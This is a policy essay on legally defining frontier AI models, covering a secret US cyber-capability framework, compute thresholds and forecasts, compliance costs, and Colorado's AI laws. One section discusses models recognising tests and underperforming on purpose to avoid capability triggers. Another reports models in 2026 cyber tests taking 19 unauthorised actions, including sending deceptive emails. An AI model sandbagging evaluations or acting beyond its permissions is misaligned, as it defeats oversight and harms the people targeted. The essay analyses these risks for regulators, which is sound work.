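President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 requires officials to develop a classified process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and determine the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects government networks, makes the determination after consulting other officials.

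Under the order, developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Both steps are voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

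The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered model, and that a voluntary scheme may leave gaps if major developers decline to join or the criteria are too narrow. A developer can escape the definition by declining, and the only deterrent is whatever it would lose by doing so.

That loss may still be considerable. One source told Axios that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The policy analyst Adam Thierer calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026).

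The White House finished the framework for this voluntary scheme by its August deadline but did not publish it. According to the sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, it covers models that are closed-source (the developer keeps the parameters private), have state-of-the-art capabilities *and* present national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two criteria, and a source told Axios in September that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

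If the reports are right, the first criterion excludes models that anyone can download, including the Chinese models Kimi K3, from Moonshot, and Qwen, from Alibaba. Yet users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and its developer cannot withdraw it, so publishing a dangerous model generally makes it *more* dangerous. The exclusion makes more sense as a judgement about which developers would cooperate than as one about danger. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those Chinese models. That reasoning applies less well to an American company planning an open release, since it could cooperate before publishing.

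Smaller laboratories disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. Nolan reports that some expect fewer obstacles as they try to catch up, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval.

### Secret tests and fair notice

Little about the definition has become public since. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the White House would not broadcast information "just because things are unclassified". Companies that reviewed the framework at the August meeting could not scan or photograph it. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes a lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy to obtain the text.

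The government replied on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". One of the exemptions the government relied on protects classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August.

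There are good reasons to keep test questions secret. A developer that has seen the questions can train a model to fail them while keeping the underlying skill. A model can also learn the answers from its training text and look more capable than it is. Questions about cyberattacks may also reveal real flaws to attackers. Secrecy becomes less effective if developers can submit many versions of a model and learn each result.

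The argument is much weaker for keeping the skill and the level secret. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria. A developer in the scheme can ask the government, but an investor, a foreign regulator or a company outside the scheme cannot check the answer. This lack of notice is tolerable while nobody faces a penalty. If Congress attached fines to the same definition, a company could break the law with no way of knowing which models the definition covered.

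A government could publish the dangerous task and the level of performance that counts but keep the test items secret, much as schools tell pupils the syllabus and the pass mark but not the exam questions. An outsider would still need to check that the items measure what the government published. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres assess the tests, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money.

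### How much depends on the tester

A low score on a test for a dangerous skill has at least three possible explanations. The model may lack the skill, the testers may not have tried hard enough to bring it out, or the model may have recognised the test and underperformed. In the last two cases, a dangerous model can fail to set off the trigger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may notice tests more often, than the company believes.

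Letting a model generate more text can substantially change its test result. In early 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had seven models attempt long simulated attacks on a company network and an industrial control system. Raising the limit per attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by as much as 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The increase required money but no special skill. If a gain of that size applied to the flaw-finding test, a model that scored 35% at the lower limit would score about 56% at the higher one, crossing the 50% threshold.

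Better use of tools has had similar effects. In late 2024, Palisade Research used a fairly simple design that let a model plan and retry, and reached 95% on a set of hacking exercises. Two earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%. The teams used different models, so only part of the difference came from the method.

A capability trigger therefore has to specify the effort put into drawing out a model's abilities as well as the score. Anthropic's first policy did so with numbers, such as using 1% of the model's training compute. In October 2024 the company replaced these with a general requirement to match the effort it would expect from potential attackers, because specific methods went out of date. The new standard corresponds more closely to the danger but is harder for an outsider to check. The company also conceded that the science was not mature enough to say how large a safety margin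 a developer should leave below a threshold.

Thorough testing is itself risky. Nolan reports that during cyber tests in July 2026, the AI Security Institute gave two models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. A regulator that requires realistic tests must therefore also require that they be run in secure environments.

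### A compute filter followed by capability tests

A full set of dangerous-capability tests is too slow and expensive to run on every model. Many proposals therefore use training compute, which is easy to check, to decide which models need testing, and then use the test results to decide which models need safeguards. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires a developer to assess what its models can do only if the developer crosses the Act's compute and size thresholds.

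If a rule covers only models that a compute filter selects and a full test finds dangerous, it misses every dangerous model the filter excludes. Joining a second filter to the first with "or" can catch some of them. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous. A full test costs $1 million per model and identifies 95% of the dangerous models it examines. The compute filter selects 60 models, 7 of them dangerous. A quick automatic test, which costs $1,000 per model, selects 52 of the other 940, 2 of them dangerous.

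| Who takes the full test | Full tests | Cost | Dangerous models found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model | 1,000 | $1 billion | 9.5 |
| Models above the compute threshold | 60 | $60 million | 6.7 |
| Models above the threshold, *or* flagged by the quick test | 112 | $113 million | 8.6 |

The combined filter costs about a ninth as much as testing everything and finds nine-tenths as many dangerous models. These figures are invented, and developers of small models would have an incentive to score low on the quick test on purpose. But the quick test gives a regulator some chance of finding a distilled or unusually efficient model that a filter based on compute alone would miss.

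Even good compute filters and skill tests don't measure the risk that comes from what a model can access and how much people rely on it. A moderately capable AI system that can alter a company's security software may pose more risk than a more capable one with no access to anything. Anthropic's third threshold covers this case because its criteria include reliance and access.

A model can also become more dangerous after passing its tests, as developers give it better tools or train it further. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, *or* after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. The second criterion covered gains that needed little compute, but an improvement made just after an assessment could go untested for six months.

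## What broad definitions cost

Joining criteria with "or" covers dangerous systems that a narrower rule would miss, but it also covers harmless ones. The 2023 chip rules covered a gaming card, and states with missile defences fear that a weapons treaty would cover their defences too. This extra coverage costs money, and if it costs enough, legislators may repeal the rule before it protects anyone.

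### How many models cross each threshold

A compute threshold covers more models every year without anyone amending it, because developers keep training larger ones. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It listed another 22 that it believed were below that threshold but could not rule out. Where developers had published too little to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch often estimated it from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

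| Threshold | Counted in 2025 | Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) | Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | At least 324 | No headline forecast | No headline forecast |
| 10²⁵ | 33, and perhaps 22 more | No headline forecast | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | About 30 by the start of 2027, over 200 by the start of 2030 | 81 (45 to 148) |

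The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. Epoch's figure for the start of 2027 is a forecast for roughly the present. It may be too high, since the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶.

Epoch AI first projected the largest training run of each year from spending on hardware, computation per dollar and the length of training. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest one as they were in 2010–2024, and counted how many would exceed each threshold. The main forecast, which assumes that the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, is 235 models in 2030. That forecast falls to 61 if spending on a single computing cluster stalls at $30 billion and few companies stay near the front, and rises to 528 if spending reaches $1 trillion and many companies keep up.

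Kumar and Manning started instead from the total computation companies will use for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. To divide that among models of different sizes, they used a pattern in data from 2017 to 2023, in which each tenfold step up in model size received roughly ten times as much computation in total. Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. It included only 156 of the 324 models above 10²³.

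A fixed threshold for training computation comes to cover many models because larger models also receive more computation in total. If models that each use ten times as much computation together receive ten times as much, there must be about as many of them as in the size band below. Suppose developers release 15 models a year in each tenfold band, and the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, which is about two-thirds of a band. The number of models released above the threshold would then rise by about 10 each year.

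| Years after the largest run reaches the threshold | Largest run, as a multiple of the threshold | New models above it that year | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 21 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 97 | 30 | 60 |
| 4 | 450 | 40 | 100 |
| 5 | 2,100 | 50 | 150 |

The first model that Epoch put above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, so the second row corresponds roughly to early 2027 and the last to early 2030. This simple calculation matches Epoch's forecast of 30 models for 2027 but falls below its forecast for 2030, partly because Epoch expects developers to release more models each year.

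However, the number of models overstates the burden. The 33 models above 10²⁵ came from only 12 developers, and a company can use one safety framework for all its models. A given law would also not cover every model. Kumar and Manning point out that some models are available only in China, but also that companies that modify a model may acquire duties that the forecast does not count.

### Moving the threshold

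A legislature can also let the threshold rise. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers any model whose training run is within a factor of ten of the largest to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" and recommends that a federal body keep updating a definition based on dangerous capabilities. It notes that the European Commission can amend its own threshold, whereas California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the threshold.

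A threshold tied to the largest training run can stop covering a model that has not changed. For example, if the threshold is a tenth of the largest run and that run used 5 × 10²⁷ operations, a model trained with 6 × 10²⁶ is covered. When a rival trains a model with 10²⁸, the threshold rises to 10²⁷ and the first model is no longer covered. If the rival does not disclose how many operations it used, the first developer cannot tell that this has happened. Like SB 1047's cost floor, a moving threshold is better suited to dangers that society learns to defend against than to dangers that stay fixed.

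### What compliance costs

Estimates of compliance costs differ widely, mainly because they count different things. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. The same year, the Center for Data Innovation estimated that a small business with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000, and that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years.

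The gap comes largely from the quality management system that the Act requires, a company's documented procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. A study for the Commission estimated that this system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, so the top of the range plus a year's maintenance is about €400,000. A company needs only one system, however many AI products it sells, and many companies already have something similar. The 17% increase in development costs that Yew and colleagues cite comes from the same study. Researchers at CEPS, the think tank that helped to write the study, replied to critics that the 17% applies only to a company that doesn't already meet any of the requirements. All these estimates are for the proposed Act, not the final version.

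California provides a rare estimate of what a narrower definition saves. The state's privacy agency first proposed rules for technology that makes decisions, replaces human decision-making *or* substantially facilitates it. In 2025 it dropped "substantially facilitates", along with rules on behavioural advertising. CalMatters reported that agency staff expected the changes to cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million and to exempt 90% of the businesses originally covered. If both figures are right, the average cost per covered business rises by about 70%, so the exempted businesses must have had relatively low costs on average. The estimate does not include what the public lost when those businesses no longer had to comply.

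Fixed costs matter most for small models. At the price assumed earlier, $140 million for 10²⁶ operations, a compliance bill of $400,000 adds 0.3% to the cost of training. At 10²⁵ operations it adds 3%. At 10²³, training costs $140,000, so the bill is nearly three times the training cost. A legislature that wants the same duties for every model above 10²³ will therefore be under pressure to choose duties that the smallest developers can afford, and these may be too weak for the largest.

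Tiered duties are the obvious remedy. The law can require a short notification from every covered developer and reserve audits for a smaller group. This makes a false alarm less harmful relative to a missed danger. In the earlier example with 200 models, "or" was the better rule if a miss was more than about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. A legislature that considers a miss only as bad as an unnecessary audit would therefore prefer "and". But if an unnecessary notification is a hundredth as bad as an unnecessary audit, the same miss is as bad as 100 unnecessary notifications, which is well above the threshold of 17 and makes "or" the better rule.

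But that calculation holds only if a notification prevents as much harm as an audit, which requires someone to read it and act. Each tier also needs its own definition. An upper tier that joins its criteria with "and" is as easy to avoid as any other rule written that way, however broad the lower tier is.

### Regulators' attention

Broad coverage also takes up officials' time. Suppose a regulator has ten specialists who each spend 200 days a year on reviews. Their 2,000 days come to about 60 per model for 33 models, but only about 12 per model for the 165 that Kumar and Manning expect to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Twelve days may not be enough to test a model for even one dangerous skill.

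The regulator can spend more time on some models than on others. If it takes half a day to read a notification, 165 notifications take about 83 days. The specialists can then spend some 96 days on each of the 20 models that look most worrying. This works if notifications contain the right information. Developers cannot report a dangerous skill they have not looked for, and those that want to avoid attention can describe their models blandly. But even from a bland notification, the regulator learns that the model exists and whom to ask about it, which it might not learn under a narrow definition.

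### Ordinary machines

The legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley argue in *You Might Be a Robot* (2020) that there may be no right definition of a robot or of AI. Experts have not agreed on one, and the technology changes so quickly that any definition soon covers too much, too little or the wrong things. A California law, for example, requires some automated social media accounts to disclose that they are bots. They think its definition of a bot is so broad that a person could meet it just by relying on smartphone software. Federal vehicle safety standards are too narrow, because they are written for human drivers and don't allow for a machine that might drive better.

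The features lawmakers use to describe AI, such as automation or making recommendations, also describe simpler machines. A thermostat responds to its surroundings, and a spreadsheet can rank job applicants. Adding alternatives with "or" to cover future techniques makes this problem worse, because each one may also describe an ordinary device.

Casey and Lemley advise lawmakers to "regulate verbs, not nouns", for example by prohibiting deception by a person or a program. Where the law must separate robots from other things, they prefer that courts decide case by case. If a written definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and treat it as temporary. This is good advice for harms that courts can recognise afterwards, but it is less useful for a duty that must begin before training ends, when the model has not yet done anything and its developer needs to know whether to hire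 an auditor.

A rebuttable presumption, like the EU's for large models, is another way to deal with ordinary machines, but proof costs money. The "or" rule in the earlier example covered about 47 harmless models. If proving each one harmless cost $50,000, developers would spend about $2.35 million in total. A large company could easily afford $50,000, but a volunteer who publishes an open-source model might withdraw it instead. The regulator must also read the submissions, and if it has too few staff, it will either approve them unread or keep harmless products waiting.

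### Colorado's attempt at breadth

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on AI in decisions about jobs, homes, loans and other important matters. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin. They first postponed it from February to June 2026. Then, on 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the original law never took effect.

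Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered any AI system that made a "consequential decision" *or* was a "substantial factor" in making one. The state's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers "automated decision-making technology" that companies use to "materially influence" such a decision.

| Part of the definition | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Infers from its inputs how to generate outputs | Processes personal data *and* uses computation to generate output for decisions about individuals |
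| Role in the decision | Assists *and* is capable of altering the outcome | Is more than a trivial factor *and* affects the outcome |
| Calculators, databases and spell-checkers | Excluded unless they are a substantial factor | Excluded |
| Spreadsheets | Excluded unless they are a substantial factor | Excluded if they need human analysis *and* do not use machine learning |
| Legal services | Covered | Not listed |
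| Main duties | Reasonable care, a risk programme and yearly impact assessments | Notices, explanations, correction of data and human review |

The old exclusion for calculators had no effect, because it applied only to calculators that were not a substantial factor in a decision, and the law did not cover those anyway. The new exclusion does remove some tools from the law, but the legislature attached conditions to spreadsheets and not to databases, so a vendor has a reason to describe its scoring tool as a database function.

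The change from "capable of altering" to "affects" also narrows the law. Suppose a landlord rejects an applicant who has no income, and the landlord's software also gave the applicant a low score. The score could have altered the outcome, which was enough under the 2024 wording. Under the new wording, the landlord can argue that the score made no difference. But before using the software, the landlord must decide whether to give notice, without knowing whether the score will matter.

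The new definition looks broader in one respect. Legislative analysts had assumed that the 2024 law did not cover most of the state's existing computer systems, because these follow rules that humans wrote. The 2026 definition does not require a system to infer anything, so, read literally, it covers a program that applies a fixed formula to decide who gets a public benefit.

Colorado's 2026 law burdens small and open-source developers less than the 2024 law did. Under the 2024 law, anyone doing business in Colorado who built or substantially modified an AI system could be a developer, even without knowing that someone else was using the system to screen tenants. The 2026 law excludes the maker of a component that another company builds into a covered system without the maker's knowledge. It also releases the original developer if an unaffiliated company changes the system's purpose. These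 exclusions reduce uncertainty, but they also give developers a reason not to ask what their customers do.

### Whether breadth survived

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law's scope as significantly narrower, while Morrison Foerster (2026) finds that it "retains broad applicability". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the legislature narrowed the definition slightly but kept most of the important decisions within it. It cut the duties much more than the coverage. Colorado's experience suggests that broad coverage can survive politically if the duties are light. It is weak evidence that breadth alone led to the first law's repeal, because critics also objected to the law's complexity and a lawsuit added to the pressure.

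The 2024 wording created confusion about cost. According to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024), the state's Judicial Department estimated that it needed $673,957 and 7.6 full-time posts in the first year. It had made the mistake that Casey and Lemley warn about, assuming that the law covered any work done within an electronic system, such as a computer, and not by a human. The analysts assumed a narrower reading and gave the department nothing. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) records that the next year the department asked for 7.0 posts and received 0.5, for a system that assigns risk scores to people on probation. Other agencies also disagreed about which of their systems the law covered.

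### Vagueness and selective enforcement

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 law. It argued that the law was "unconstitutionally vague" and "invites arbitrary enforcement" (Colorado Sun, 2026). The terms it called poorly defined included "high-risk artificial intelligence system", the core of the coverage definition (Mealey's, *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*). The US Justice Department joined the case. The attorney general agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and the legislature replaced it before the court ruled on the argument.

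A law can be broad without being vague, as a law covering every computer would be. American courts object when people cannot tell what a law covers or when officials have too much discretion in applying it, though they usually tolerate vagueness more in economic rules than in criminal ones. Joining two numerical thresholds with "or" does not make a law vague. Colorado's difficulty came from vague terms such as "substantial factor". A narrow law could also contain such terms, but the confusion affects more companies when the law is broad.

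Rules with examples can make such terms clearer. The 2026 law lets the attorney general define "materially influence" through presumptions and illustrations, and the attorney general's office asked for comments on both a low and a high threshold. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) says that the October draft goes beyond the statute and that businesses will see the final rules only shortly before they take effect. The Chamber wants at least twelve months to comply. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations want stronger rules.

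When a law covers more companies than officials can investigate, they have to choose which ones to pursue. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new law's disclosure requirements and consumer rights. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) provides 0.4 of a post for one year to write the rules, and expects existing staff to handle complaints. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objects that the promise is not binding and that nobody has defined those words. An honest company that reads the law cautiously may therefore pay for notices and human reviews while a competitor ignores the law and faces no action from the state.

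Until 2030, Colorado's law gives a violator 60 days to correct a problem before the attorney general can sue. The attorney general can refuse this time if a correction does not seem possible, or if the violation was demonstrably knowing or repeated. The 60 days protect a company that misread the definition, but a company that expects to get them also has a reason to spend nothing on compliance until it receives a letter. If companies had to notify the attorney general, the state would at least know which ones consider themselves covered, but the law requires them to notify consumers instead.
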